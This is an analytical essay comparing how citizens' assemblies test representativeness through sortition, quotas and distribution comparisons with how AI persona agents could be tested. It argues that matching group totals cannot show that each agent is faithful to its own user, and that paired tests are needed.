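# Can the representativeness tests of citizens' assemblies show that AI persona agents faithfully represent their users?

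## Representing a public and representing a person

A citizens' assembly is a body of ordinary people, chosen by lot within quotas, that learns about a public issue, deliberates and makes recommendations. A persona agent is a language-model agent instructed or trained to speak as, or for, a described person. People call both "representative" but mean something different in each case.

When the organisers of a 40-seat citizens' assembly compare its members with the census and find roughly the right number of women, pensioners, people without a degree and people from the countryside, they have shown that the panel resembles the country on those attributes. A tenant might send a persona agent in her place to the committee meeting that will decide on a rent increase because she has to work that evening, a case much like one that Low and Duys describe in *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*.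 She needs the agent to take the position she would have taken, and to give way only where she would have given way. It makes no difference to her whether the agent resembles the country.

A single agent has no distribution to compare with a census. But if all 40 tenants in the building send agents, we can total the agents' answers and compare them with the tenants' own answers, or with the whole city's, much as the organisers compared their panel with the census. Would a good match give the tenant any reason to trust her own agent?

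### Assemblies and sortition

Sortition is selection by lot. Because many people decline to serve, organisers select members in two stages rather than in the single draw from the whole population that theorists tend to imagine. *Maximally Random Sortition* (de Azevedo and Gölz, 2026) describes the process. Organisers invite a large random sample, then fill the seats through a second lottery, constrained by quotas, from the pool of people who accept. DemocracyNext's *Assembling an Assembly Guide* puts the usual number of invitations at 10,000 to 30,000, though some organisers send fewer. The first state-wide assembly in North Rhine-Westphalia met from April to June 2026 to discuss digital technology and AI in the lives of older people and those who need care. According to *Citizens' assembly on public services with AI*, its organisers invited 5,000 residents and seated 80, and the panel reflected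 the state's population in age, gender, origin, size of community and education.

Organisers use a lottery and quotas because an open call would attract the people with the most interest or stake in the issue, as the OECD notes in its glossary of deliberative processes. The aim is to produce a small copy of the public. This assumes that the opinions of a small representative sample can stand for those of the whole population, which Revel and Pénigaud (2025) call the microcosm hypothesis in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*. They find the same assumption in ordinary opinion polls and in deliberative polls, in which researchers survey a sample before and after its members learn about an issue and discuss it.

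The microcosm hypothesis concerns the public in the aggregate. If the panel includes a 58-year-old electrician from a mountain village, she does not sit there on behalf of another individual who fits that description. Nobody checks whether the two agree, and the inference from panel to public does not require such a check.

### Three ways to build a persona agent

People proposed software that acts as a citizen's political proxy before language models made it practical. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, trace these proposals back to 2005 and include "augmented democracy", a 2019 proposal to pair each citizen with a digital twin that takes part in politics on the citizen's behalf. Developers now build such proxies from three main kinds of material.

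The simplest way to build a persona agent is from a demographic description. The developer writes a person's age, gender, race, education and political leaning into the model's instructions and has the model answer as such a person would. Two users with the same description therefore get the same agent.

Survey answers are more specific. The instructions contain the person's questionnaire answers, and the model extrapolates from them to new questions.

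An interview gives the model the person's own words. The developer can put the whole transcript into the instructions, or have the model write notes from the interview and store them as a memory. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026), a study of a public platform for such agents, describes the stored-memory design. The agent interviews its user and keeps a free-text document of what the model selects to record. When a new deliberation opens, the model writes an opinion for the user from that document, often without consulting her. Unlike a transcript, such a memory is already a selection and paraphrase of what the user said.

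Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, compared these materials on the same people. They recruited 1,052 US adults, used an AI voice interviewer to interview each for about two hours, and gave them surveys and economic games. They then had a language model (Claude Opus 5.5 in the paper's current version) answer questions as each participant, without seeing that participant's real answers to those questions. The scores below are for 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes and circumstances.

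| What the model received about the person | Share of answers that matched the person's own |
|---|---|
| Nothing: everyone gets the sample's most common answer | 59.3% |
| Demographic description | 60.4% |
| Survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview transcript | 69.4% |
| Survey answers and interview transcript | 72.8% |
| For comparison: the same people, asked again two weeks later | 79.5% |

The demographic agents did barely better than giving everyone the most common answer. Surveys and interviews each added about nine points. Agents given both came within seven points of how consistently people repeat their own answers (test-retest consistency), which is the usual benchmark because people do not always answer the same way twice.

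More material does not always make a better agent. In the economic games, where participants made choices with real money at stake, the richer agents of Park and colleagues were no more accurate than the demographic ones. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports a similar result. On new tasks, agents built from extensive individual data scored 0.748 for individual accuracy, compared with 0.746 for agents built from demographics alone and 0.629 for random answers. The richer agents correlated somewhat better with their humans, but the correlation was still modest. Past answers may help most when the new question resembles the old ones, and the rent increase may not resemble anything the tenant has discussed with her agent.

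### Standing for and acting for

Any of the three methods can serve two different purposes. One is to simulate a population, for example to pilot a questionnaire or predict how voters would react to a new policy. The first language-model simulations had this purpose. According to *Mind the Gaps* (2026), Argyle and colleagues gave a model the demographic backgrounds of real people and recovered the spread of opinion in many subgroups. They called the results "silicon samples", and they checked the aggregate distribution but not whether any simulated respondent matched the real person it was based on. This was reasonable for their purpose, because when simulated respondents err in opposite directions, their errors cancel out in the aggregate.

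An agent may instead act for a named user who is absent. Low and colleagues call this AI-delegated deliberation and distinguish it from simulation, in which the people simulated usually cannot see or correct what a model produces in their name. Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, define representation in this setting as making an absent individual's preferences present in the process through a proxy agent. They say this requires "individual fidelity", a requirement they do not find in earlier simulation work. The tenant's agent represents her in this sense, so if it wrongly accepts the rent increase, a neighbour's agent wrongly opposing it does not correct the error for her.

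Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967) named the two relations "standing for" others and "acting for" them. One form of standing for others is descriptive representation, in which the representative resembles the represented. Acting for them, or substantive representation, is conduct on their behalf, as when a lawyer who is not a tenant represents one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Political Representation*, descriptive representation is judged by the accuracy of the resemblance, and substantive representation by how well the representative's conduct serves the represented. Pitkin's own formula for representing was "acting in the interest of the represented, in a manner responsive to them". A 2011 post on the sortition blog Equality by Lot applies the distinction to random selection, arguing that descriptive representation does not cover what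 representatives do and that active representation does not depend on who does it.

*Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation* points out that German has separate verbs for two senses of "represent": *vertreten* for an agent or lawyer acting for somebody, and *darstellen* for a picture depicting something. The article also criticises Pitkin's term "standing for" because it leaves out that a picture portrays its subject *as* something. This criticism applies to persona agents because each contains a portrait of its user. Before the agent can act for the tenant, its instructions or memory must portray her as something, perhaps as a careful saver who would pay a little more for a working lift. If that portrait is wrong, the agent can follow it diligently and still misrepresent her.

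Pitkin's two relations therefore overlap. Fidelity, the closeness of an agent's statements and choices to those its user would make, is a resemblance to one person, whereas the organisers of an assembly look for a group's resemblance to a population. Assembly members also act for people as well as standing for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Mark Warren's account of the British Columbia Citizens' Assembly, whose lay members were asked to design an electoral system on behalf of their fellow citizens. Comparing the members' ages and postcodes with the census could not show how well they did this.

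Fidelity is also only part of what Pitkin meant by acting for someone. An agent could repeat the tenant's wishes exactly even when those wishes harm her interests, and it could predict her perfectly even if she never authorised it to speak for her. Theorists have no agreed way to measure interests, and according to the encyclopedia, many political scientists have turned to expressed preferences for that reason. Fidelity to what the user would say and choose is a more modest requirement, but it is testable.

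### Distribution tests and paired tests

A distribution test compares group totals or shares and ignores who gave which answer. *Composition*, a University of Zurich page on the 2025 Swiss Citizens' Assembly, reports one such test. It compares the members with the resident population on gender, age, education, political orientation, voting frequency and place of residence, and finds a close match with small gaps. For instance, people who seldom vote are slightly underrepresented. The organisers need only the totals for the members and the population to make this comparison.

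A common measure for such comparisons is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of shares. It runs from 0, where the shares are identical, to 1, where they do not overlap.

A paired test compares each agent's answer with its own user's answer. The score is the share of pairs that agree, or some measure of how far apart the two answers in a pair are. The figures from Park and colleagues in the table above come from paired tests.

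If 24 of the building's 40 tenants oppose the rent increase and 16 accept it, and their agents also split 24 to 16, the total variation distance is 0, a perfect score. All 40 agents may agree with their own tenants. But the totals would be the same if the agents of all 16 accepting tenants opposed the increase and the agents of 16 opposing tenants accepted it, in which case only 8 agents would agree with their tenants. If the agents were assigned to tenants at random, about 21 would agree with their tenants on average, and the totals would still match perfectly. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement*, make the same point about synthetic survey data. Reassigning the answers at random across people leaves the aggregate result unchanged but removes the information about individuals.

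An agent set can also do better on pairs and worse on totals. Suppose the model has no information about any particular tenant's views and makes every agent oppose the increase because most tenants do. Then 24 of the 40 agents agree with their tenants, more than under the random deal, but the distance between the totals rises from 0 to 0.4. Something like this happens with real models. In one case in *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation* (2026), a model received fuller profiles for a question about immigration. Its accuracy for individuals rose, but it predicted the answer "Quite good" too often, and its predictions moved away from the population's true distribution. On a question about media use, fuller profiles had the opposite effect. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) advises researchers to state the level at which they have tested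 an agent, since a digital twin can pass at one level and fail at another.

If the committee simply counts votes on a single question, the shuffled agents produce the same decision as the faithful ones, and no tenant's rent changes. But it matters which tenant holds which view once the committee hears reasons, offers a compromise to the tenants who object, or gives larger flats more votes. Even in a simple vote, an agent that votes against its tenant's opinion represents someone else instead of her.

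The question, then, is whether passing a distribution test gives reason to believe that each agent would also pass a paired test against its own user. The answer depends partly on whose totals the agents are compared with. If every agent agreed with its user, the agents' totals would match the users' totals, so a mismatch proves that some agents are wrong. If the agents in the building had split 30 to 10, for example, at least six would have to disagree with their tenants. A mismatch with the public's totals doesn't prove this, because faithful agents would match those totals only if their users resembled the public. In either case, a pass is evidence of fidelity only to the extent that unfaithful agents would probably have failed.

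## How citizens' assemblies select members and test representativeness

A citizens' assembly usually matches the census well because its organisers choose members to match it. If their rules require between 20 and 22 women on a panel of 40, the panel can't have only 12. The match on gender is therefore weak evidence about the members' opinions or experience, unless something else in the selection links these to the attributes the organisers controlled. Whether such a link exists depends on who receives an invitation, who accepts it and how the lottery works.

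### Invitations and volunteers

If k seats were filled by a single random draw from a whole population of n people, each person would have a k/n chance of being chosen, and a group that made up 10% of the population would get 10% of the seats on average, even if nobody had thought to count that group. But *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) reports that typically only 2 to 5% of the people whom practitioners contact are willing to serve, and that those people differ from the rest.

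*The Limits of Representativeness in Citizens' Assemblies* (Spada and Peixoto, 2025) found a median acceptance rate of 4% among the 343 processes in an OECD database that reported one. Nine in ten had a rate below 11%. These figures are rough because organisers count acceptance differently. For the UK's Citizens' Assembly on Brexit in 2017, the organisers contacted 5,000 people, of whom 2,742 expressed interest and 1,155 agreed to enter the pool. The acceptance rate is 55% if it counts everyone who expressed interest, or 23% if it counts only those who agreed to enter the pool.

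Climate Assembly UK, a 2020 assembly on how the country should reach net zero emissions, had a response rate closer to the usual one. Its organisers posted 30,000 invitations to random addresses, 80% of them across all UK households and 20% in the most deprived areas, where they expected fewer replies. Members of parliament, local councillors and paid party employees could not apply. According to *Citizens assemble*, an article from IEMA, the UK's professional body for environmental managers, more than 1,500 people confirmed that they were available, a response rate of about 5%. They formed the pool for 110 seats.

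Some differences between volunteers and everybody else are easy to see. Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021), in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies*, give the example of graduates, who accept invitations more often than others and so are overrepresented in the pool. Organisers notice this because they ask volunteers about their education. Other differences are harder to detect. Spada and Peixoto cite a study by Vincent Jacquet of why people decline. Some concentrate on their private lives, doubt their political competence or avoid public meetings. Others have a scheduling conflict, feel alienated from politics or expect the assembly to change nothing. A census records none of these reasons, and several could easily go together with particular opinions on the issue.

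### Quotas

A quota sets a lower and an upper limit on the number of seats for people with a given attribute. Suppose 52% of the population is female and the assembly has 40 seats. An exact match would need 20.8 women and 19.2 men. The organisers can round both figures down and give the leftover seat to the category with the larger remainder, which makes 21 women and 19 men. If they allow one seat of slack either way, any panel with 20 to 22 women and 18 to 20 men will pass. They set such limits for every category of every attribute they have chosen, and a panel is valid only if it is within all of them.

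Quotas correct for an unrepresentative pool and also protect small groups from being left out by chance. In a plain lottery for 40 seats, a group that makes up 5% of a large pool would get no seats in about one draw in eight.

Quotas on single attributes do not control combinations of attributes. A panel with the right number of women and the right number of young people may still have too few young women, as Flanigan and colleagues pointed out in 2020. Organisers can add quotas for a few combinations, such as gender and race together, but not for all of them. According to *Boosting Sortition via Proportional Representation* (2024), the number of combinations can grow exponentially with the number of attributes, until the panel has too few seats to cover them all. Spada and Peixoto give an example with five attributes, four of which divide the population into five equal groups and one into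 two. That gives 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 × 2 = 1,250 combinations, so an assembly would need 1,250 members to include one person from each.

### The lottery

According to *Can a Few Decide for Many?* (2024), the sociologist Fredrik Engelstad named two main advantages that people claim for sortition: it represents the population, and it is fair in the sense that everybody has the same chance of selection. When the pool doesn't match the population, quotas bring the two into conflict.

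Suppose ten people, eight graduates and two non-graduates, volunteer for an assembly with four seats. Half the population has a degree, so the organisers reserve two seats for graduates and two for non-graduates. Each graduate then has a 2/8, or 0.25, chance of a seat, while both non-graduates are certain to get one. Without the quota, each volunteer would have had a chance of 0.4.

Selecting a smaller share of the graduate volunteers can give graduates and non-graduates the same chance of joining the panel at the time they are invited. Suppose the organisers invited 50 graduates and 50 non-graduates, and 16% of the graduates and 4% of the non-graduates volunteered. If the organisers then selected a quarter of the graduate volunteers and all of the non-graduate volunteers, an invited graduate's chance of joining the panel was 0.16 × 0.25 = 0.04, and an invited non-graduate's was 0.04 × 1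 = 0.04.

Flanigan and colleagues built their 2020 algorithm on this principle. If volunteer *i* had a probability *q*ᵢ of accepting an invitation, the algorithm aims to select her from the pool with probability

*k* × (1/*q*ᵢ) / Σ(1/*q*ⱼ),

where *k* is the number of seats and the sum runs over everybody in the pool. With *q* = 0.16 for graduates and 0.04 for non-graduates, the formula gives 0.25 and 1 again. The difficulty is that nobody observes *q*. Organisers have data only on the people who accepted, so Flanigan and colleagues estimated it by comparing the pool with survey data on the general population. Such an estimate can use only attributes that appear in both.

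The calculation also treats all non-graduates alike. Suppose the two who volunteered care a great deal about the issue and the other 48 hardly care at all. The quota still gives non-graduates the right number of seats, but the people in those seats care far more about the issue than most non-graduates do.

Many different panels can usually meet the quotas, so the organisers can choose whose chances of selection to favour. In the small example, a procedure that always seated the same two graduates would satisfy the quota but give the other six no chance. Older selection algorithms had a milder form of this problem. They filled the seats one at a time, avoiding people who seemed likely to cause a quota violation later, and nobody controlled each person's resulting chance of selection.

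LEXIMIN, the algorithm that Flanigan and colleagues published in 2021, sets each volunteer's chance of selection before drawing a panel. It makes the lowest chance as high as the quotas allow, then the second-lowest, and so on. In the example, each graduate has a 0.25 chance, and the two non-graduates are certain to be selected because every valid panel includes them. For a real pool, the algorithm builds a set of valid panels, calculates a probability for each, and draws one using those probabilities. For an assembly in Michigan, the organisers converted the probabilities into a list of 1,000 numbered panels and drew the three digits of the winning number live from lottery machines.

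LEXIMIN made selection much fairer in one real pool, which had 1,727 volunteers for 110 seats. Equal chances would have been 6.4% each. The volunteer least likely to be selected had a chance of at most 0.03% under the older algorithm that Flanigan and colleagues used for comparison, and 2.6% under LEXIMIN. But LEXIMIN equalises chances only among people who have already volunteered. It doesn't account for how likely they were to volunteer, and it accounts for an opinion only if the organisers have set a quota on it.

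Equal chances for individuals also don't determine which people end up on a panel together. The usual implementation of LEXIMIN spreads its probability over relatively few panels. De Azevedo and Gölz tested how this affects attributes without a quota. They took 86 real selection problems, removed one attribute at a time from the quotas, and calculated how often the selected panels still satisfied the missing quota. In many cases, the usual implementation had no chance of selecting a panel that did. When they kept LEXIMIN's individual chances but spread the probability as evenly as possible over all valid panels, the selected panels satisfied the missing quotas more often. So a lottery can be fair to every volunteer and still, because of how it is computed, exclude every panel that would have represented some unmeasured attribute.

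All of this relies on what volunteers report about themselves. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) describes the usual procedure, in which everyone in the pool reports their own attributes for the quotas. If one of the eight graduates hid her degree, the pool would appear to have seven graduates and three non-graduates, and her chance of selection would rise from one in four to two in three. De Azevedo and Gölz cite a proof that under LEXIMIN, as the pool grows, dishonest volunteers can in the worst case raise their chance of selection from near zero to near certainty.

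### Checking attitudes

Organisers can set a quota for an attitude if they can measure it. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* mentions right-leaning voters, alongside women, as a group that might have a quota. The census does not record attitudes, so the target has to come from an opinion poll.

Climate Assembly UK matched its members to the population on concern about climate change, using figures from the polling company Ipsos MORI. According to its official report, the organisers asked volunteers a few questions about their demographics and attitudes when they replied to the invitation. A computer then selected 110 members to fit six demographic and geographic criteria and the population's answers to the attitude question. The members compared with the population as follows.

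| Concern about climate change | UK population | Assembly members |
|---|---|---|
| Very concerned | 51.8% | 49.1% |
| Fairly concerned | 33.2% | 32.7% |
| Not very concerned | 9.3% | 14.5% |
| Not at all concerned | 5.1% | 2.7% |
| Other | 0.6% | 0.9% |

The total variation distance between the two columns is about 0.06, so about six of the 110 seats would have to go to people in other groups for the columns to match. Part of the gap was deliberate, because the organisers used five spare seats to strengthen groups that were very small or likely to drop out, and people with little or no concern about climate change ended up with about three seats more than their share. Without the quota, the assembly might well have attracted mainly people who were already worried about climate change.

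However, organisers cannot fill a quota if nobody in that group volunteers. *Details of jury recruitment* describes a smaller climate jury in the UK for which nobody who replied was "not at all concerned". The organisers tried to compensate by recruiting more people who were "not very" concerned, but one of those dropped out before the start. The jury matched the population on gender, age, ethnicity and disability, so a check of only those four attributes would not have shown that people who were "not at all concerned" were missing.

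Deliberative polling instead checks attitudes by surveying a random sample before inviting its members to deliberate. *Considered Opinions*, by Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell, reports on the first deliberative poll, which brought 301 people to Manchester in April 1994 to discuss crime. According to *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation*, deliberative polling aims to show what the entire public would think under good conditions.

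Because the survey comes before the invitation, the researchers know the prior opinions of people who did not attend. They can compare participants with non-participants not only on age and education but also on left-right position and the questions the event will discuss. America in One Room, a 2019 deliberative poll of US registered voters, produced data of this kind. According to Participedia, an online catalogue of public participation projects, 2,741 people in the group chosen for invitation completed the first questionnaire and 526 became delegates, which left 2,215 non-participants for comparison. A separate control group of 1,101 people answered the questionnaire without being invited, and most answered again afterwards, so the researchers could distinguish the event's effect from the effect of anything else that happened in the meantime.

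A close match between participants and non-participants is better evidence than a match on quotas, because the selection rules don't guarantee it. If only people with strong views had travelled to the event, the comparison could have revealed it. But everyone compared had agreed to answer a survey, and the delegates to America in One Room all came from a standing survey panel. The comparison leaves out people who refuse both surveys and events, so it cannot detect how they differ.

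### Which attributes matter, and what happens to the ones left out

Organisers cannot set quotas on every attribute, so they have to decide which ones count. They could ask the public, as Kalayci, Varsamis and colleagues (2026) did with two conjoint surveys in *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies*. In a conjoint survey, respondents choose between invented profiles whose attributes the researchers vary at random.

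In the first survey, 1,151 people in the UK each made five choices for an assembly with a general remit and five for an assembly on climate change. Each time, they saw two imaginary candidates and chose the one who would better represent them, as someone with a similar background, experiences and concerns. Every profile gave the candidate's gender, age group, type of area, ethnicity, disability status, education and region. Profiles for the general assembly also gave party, and those for the climate assembly gave concern about climate change. In the second survey, a separate sample of 576 people each made ten choices for a climate assembly and saw both party and climate concern. For nearly every respondent and attribute, each candidate had an even chance of matching the respondent, independently of the other attributes. The researchers could therefore estimate how much a mismatch on one attribute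 alone reduced a candidate's chance of being chosen.

In the general assembly, a mismatch on party hurt candidates most. In the climate assembly, a mismatch on climate concern hurt them most when respondents could not see the candidates' party. When respondents could see both, party mattered most, followed by climate concern and then the demographic attributes, generally led by age and region.

Demographic resemblance still mattered, apparently more to some people than others. In the general task, a candidate from another age group lost about 21 percentage points among respondents aged 16 to 29 and about 10 among those over 60. A candidate of another gender lost about 12 points among women and 5 among men. Kalayci and colleagues treat these subgroup differences as exploratory. They also fitted a simple weighted model to the second survey and tested it on respondents whose answers were not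 used to fit it. The model predicted 60% of choices from the seven demographic attributes alone, compared with 50% for guessing, and 69% when party and climate concern were added.

A few respondents objected to the exercise. One didn't care about a representative's background, "just whether they agree with my views". Another thought that ethnicity, gender and disability mattered for including such groups in the assembly, but not for deciding who represented them personally. The results show that people care about opinions when they think about who would represent them, and most quotas leave opinions out. They don't show that an assembly with party quotas would decide better, or that the public would accept its decisions more readily, since respondents judged invented individuals and never a whole panel.

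Organisers might not need a quota on opinions if matching a panel on age, education and region also makes its opinions roughly representative, since all three have some connection with political views. Kalayci and colleagues checked this with an omission test. From a pool of the 1,151 respondents to the first survey, they drew 250 panels of 40 under each of four sets of rules. One was a uniform draw with no quotas. The other three used LEXIMIN, with quotas on the seven demographic attributes, on those plus party, and on those plus party and climate concern, each with one seat of slack. For every panel, they calculated the total variation distance between its members and the pool on climate concern.

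| Quotas | Mean distance on climate concern | Equivalent number of seats out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| None (uniform draw) | 0.0939 | 3.8 |
| Seven demographic attributes | 0.0945 | 3.8 |
| Demographics and party | 0.0910 | 3.6 |
| Demographics, party and climate concern | 0.0353 | 1.4 |

Seven demographic quotas did not make panels more representative on climate concern, and party quotas helped only slightly. A quota on climate concern itself helped much more, cutting the error by about 62% compared with the uniform draw. Individual panels also varied considerably around these averages. Among panels that met every demographic quota, one in twenty had seven or more seats in the wrong category of concern.

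Party helped little even though it was clearly related to climate concern in this pool (Cramér's V, a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.26). Of the 355 Labour supporters, 159 were very concerned, 158 fairly concerned, 34 not very concerned and 4 not at all concerned. A quota that gives Labour supporters twelve seats therefore leaves the number of very concerned people among those twelve almost entirely to chance. For a quota on an attribute to control an opinion, the attribute has to predict that opinion far better than party did here.

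Kalayci and colleagues repeated the test using another method of constructing panels, with 20, 40, 60 and 80 members and with tighter and looser quotas. Direct quotas on climate concern did better than the uniform draw in every feasible case. Demographic quotas, whether or not they included party, sometimes helped and sometimes hurt.

The test treated the pool as the public, so a panel scored well if it resembled the volunteers it came from. Nobody in this experiment had declined an invitation, and under all the quota rules every person had the same chance of selection. The test therefore shows that demographic quotas do not reduce the random variation in an unmeasured opinion, but not whether they would help with a pool that self-selection had already skewed. If graduates worried more about the climate and also volunteered more, an education quota would remove some of the excess concern.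 It would not remove the excess caused by worried people volunteering more at every level of education, which the climate jury suggests can be large.

### The dispute over "representative"

In *Reflections on the representativeness of citizens' assemblies and similar innovations*, a blog post written with Tiago Peixoto, Spada (2023) questioned whether organisers should call their panels representative when quotas cover only a few attributes and volunteers are a small minority. Kyle Redman, who designs and runs such assemblies, replied in Redman, Spada and Peixoto's *How representative is it really?*. Spada and Peixoto developed their case in the 2025 article.

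Spada and Peixoto object partly to the panels' small size. The median panel in the OECD database has 40 members. If 60% of the public supports a policy, a random sample of 40 has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, so support on the panel could easily be anywhere from 45% to 75%. The panel might begin with a majority against a policy that most of the public wants. They add that population lists often omit people such as immigrants and the homeless, and that nearly everyone invited declines. A larger panel would reduce the sampling error but would not address refusals. Quotas would not either, because matching people on observed attributes does not correct for unobserved ones. Spada and Peixoto suspect that those who accept share unusual characteristics. If these bear on the issue, balancing the volunteers by age and gender creates only "a facade of inclusiveness".

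Spada and Peixoto distinguish two kinds of representativeness. Input representativeness is how closely the members' initial opinions match the public's. Output representativeness is how closely the panel's final decision matches the one the whole public would reach through the same process. Even a panel with perfect input representativeness might lack output representativeness, because its members influence one another. One persuasive speaker can sway a whole panel, and another panel drawn in the same way would not have had that speaker. Spada and Peixoto compare a single assembly to one group in an experiment that needs many. To estimate what the public would decide, organisers would have to run several independent assemblies and combine the results, and they knew of nobody who had done this.

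Redman responds to the arithmetic that assemblies do not normally decide by a bare majority. In his own work, a recommendation needs the support of at least 80% of the members. This is a good reply as far as sampling error goes. If exactly half the public would support a proposal, forty people drawn at random and voting independently would reach 80% support only about once in 11,000 draws, so a panel that does reach it is very unlikely to have done so by chance.

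But assembly members do not vote independently, and the organisers have not drawn them from the whole public. Spada and Peixoto give the example of a panel choosing between options A and B. The selection has excluded the people who would have made the best arguments for B and might have persuaded everybody else. Without them the panel chooses A overwhelmingly, so the vote passes an 80% threshold even though the panel never heard those arguments. Spada and Peixoto have other objections to the threshold, such as that it favours the status quo, but this one is the most damaging to Redman's defence.

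Redman also thinks that they expect too much of stratification. He argues that a probability sample can support the claim that a panel's work reflects what the wider population would have produced, even without a seat for every combination of attributes. This is true of a probability sample of the public, but a panel drawn from the 4% who accept is a probability sample only of people who accept. Redman acknowledges the problem and wants more research on who declines. He also favours paying members properly; one proposal for an Australian assembly on housing offered 3,000 Australian dollars for eight weekend meetings. He ultimately calls assemblies "broadly representative – just not statistically representative".

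The two sides are fairly close. Redman accepts that strong claims are hard to justify, and Spada and Peixoto do not want to abolish assemblies. They would rather defend the lottery on the ground that it keeps organised groups from taking over. Early in Barack Obama's presidency, for example, the White House let people submit questions online and vote on which ones he should answer. People cast about 3.6 million votes, and seven of the ten most popular questions about the budget were about legalising marijuana, apparently because a campaign group had mobilised its supporters. A random draw makes this kind of capture much harder, whether or not the people drawn represent the country well.

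### The inference from panel to public

Organisers who claim that an assembly represents the public rely on the microcosm hypothesis. If the panel supports a recommendation, they infer that the public would probably have supported it too under the same conditions. Leaving aside the effects of group discussion, this inference depends on three premises.

1. **The panel matches the public on the attributes that the organisers measured.** Quotas secure this if volunteers describe themselves honestly and the pool contains enough people of each kind. The organisers can check it against a census or a poll.

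2. **Chance takes care of the attributes that nobody measured.** A well-designed lottery gives every sort of volunteer a fair prospect of a seat, but on a panel of 40 the result will be approximate, and the lottery cannot reach people who threw the letter away. (The users of persona agents also volunteer, often with no lottery afterwards.) Comparing participants with non-participants can provide some evidence here, though only on the questions that both groups answered.

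3. **Each seat holds a person who states their own views.** No census or poll could confirm this, and organisers do not need one to. A member may be shy or may go along with a confident neighbour, but she speaks for herself, and if the minutes misreport her she can object. When the electrician from the mountain village votes against a recommendation, the organisers do not have to ask whether the vote matches what the electrician thinks.

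## Matching a distribution and matching a person

With a persona agent, it matters whose opinion a vote expresses, and a distribution test cannot show this. After a shuffle, the tenants' agents still matched the 24-to-16 split, but only 8 of the 40 agreed with their own tenants.

If 100 users split 60 to 40 in favour of a proposal and their agents also split 60 to 40 in favour, anywhere from 20% to 100% of the agents could vote the same way as their own users. When *x* opponents have agents that vote in favour, exactly *x* supporters must have agents that vote against, because the totals match. That makes 2*x* agents that disagree with their users and 100 − 2*x* that agree. There are 40 opponents, so *x* can be anything from 0 to 40.

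If the agents' answers were assigned to users at random, a supporter would have a 0.6 chance of getting an agent in favour, and an opponent a 0.4 chance of getting an agent against. The expected rate of agreement is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, so on average 52 of the 100 agents would agree with their users. More than nine in ten random assignments would produce between 44 and 60 agreements. An operator who looked only at the totals for and against could not distinguish any of these assignments from a set of perfect agents.

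The range is narrower when opinion is lopsided, but the minority can still be badly represented. With 90 supporters and 10 opponents, matching totals guarantee at least 80% agreement between users and their agents, and assigning the agents' votes to users at random gives 82% on average. At 80%, all ten opponents have agents that vote in favour. Under random assignment, each opponent has a one-in-ten chance of an agent that shares their view. These high scores result from the size of the majority and require no information about any particular user.

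Asking more questions does not solve the problem. An operator could ask the agents 50 questions and check both the totals and the correlations between answers, such as whether agents that favour a rent cap also favour a higher property tax. But if each agent were reassigned to a different user and kept all 50 of its answers, every total and correlation would stay the same, because the set of agents would not have changed.

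*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) distinguishes three levels of fidelity. Item-mean fidelity requires the right average answer to each question, and distributional fidelity also requires the right spread and shape. Individual fidelity requires each prediction to differ from the average in the same way that person's answer does. Shuffling the predictions among people preserves the first two levels but destroys the third. The paper also reviews 52 empirical papers that used language models as stand-ins for people. By its criteria, 35 tested only averages, 11 tested distributions, and only six compared the predictions with each participant's answers across several questions.

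### Shuffling within groups

An operator might try to fix this by comparing agents and users within demographic groups. Suppose half of the 100 users are under 40. Of these 50 younger users, 40 favour the proposal, as do 20 of the 50 older users. If the agents match the totals in both groups, the lowest possible agreement between users and their own agents rises from 20% to 40%, and the agreement expected from assigning agents at random within each group is 60% instead of 52%. This test is better, but two younger users with opposite views could still have each other's agents without changing the result.

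Even this improvement depends on a gap of 40 percentage points between the age groups. If 66% of younger users and 54% of older users were in favour, random dealing within the groups would produce about 53% agreement, hardly more than the 52% expected without groups. For any question that splits 60 to 40, the expected agreement is 52% plus 48% multiplied by the share of the variation in opinion that the groups explain.

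That share is often small. *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (2026) examined three datasets in which people judged how offensive texts were. No single demographic attribute explained more than 6.2% of the variation in judgements of the same text. A share of 6.2% would raise the expected agreement to 55%. Opinions on policy may follow demographics more closely than judgements of offensiveness do, and several attributes together explain more than a single attribute does.

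Combining attributes produces smaller groups, but people within them still differ. In a survey that *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) used as a benchmark, two respondents who matched on sex, age group, education and region chose the same pair of options only 4 to 8% of the time. Shuffling within groups is impossible only when each group contains a single user, which makes the test a paired test.

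More elaborate distribution tests have the same limit. *Population Fidelity* (2026) proposes a score for how well a model recovers the size and structure of differences between groups, which a comparison of overall totals can miss. The score is useful for simulating surveys, but it would not change if two agents in the same group swapped users.

### What a mismatch proves

If every user has an agent, a mismatch between the agents' totals and the users' own totals does show that at least one agent misrepresents its user. The share of agents that disagree with their users is at least the total variation distance between the two sets of totals. If 60 users support a proposal and 40 oppose it, but their agents split 75 to 25, the distance is 0.15, so at least 15 agents are wrong. When the totals match, this minimum share is zero, but agents can still be wrong.

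A perfectly faithful set of agents must therefore match the users' totals, but a set that matches them isn't necessarily faithful. As with the tenants, the less faithful of two imperfect sets can even score better on the test. If those 15 agents are the only wrong ones, the set has 85 faithful agents. It still scores worse than a random deal that splits 60 to 40, which has about 52.

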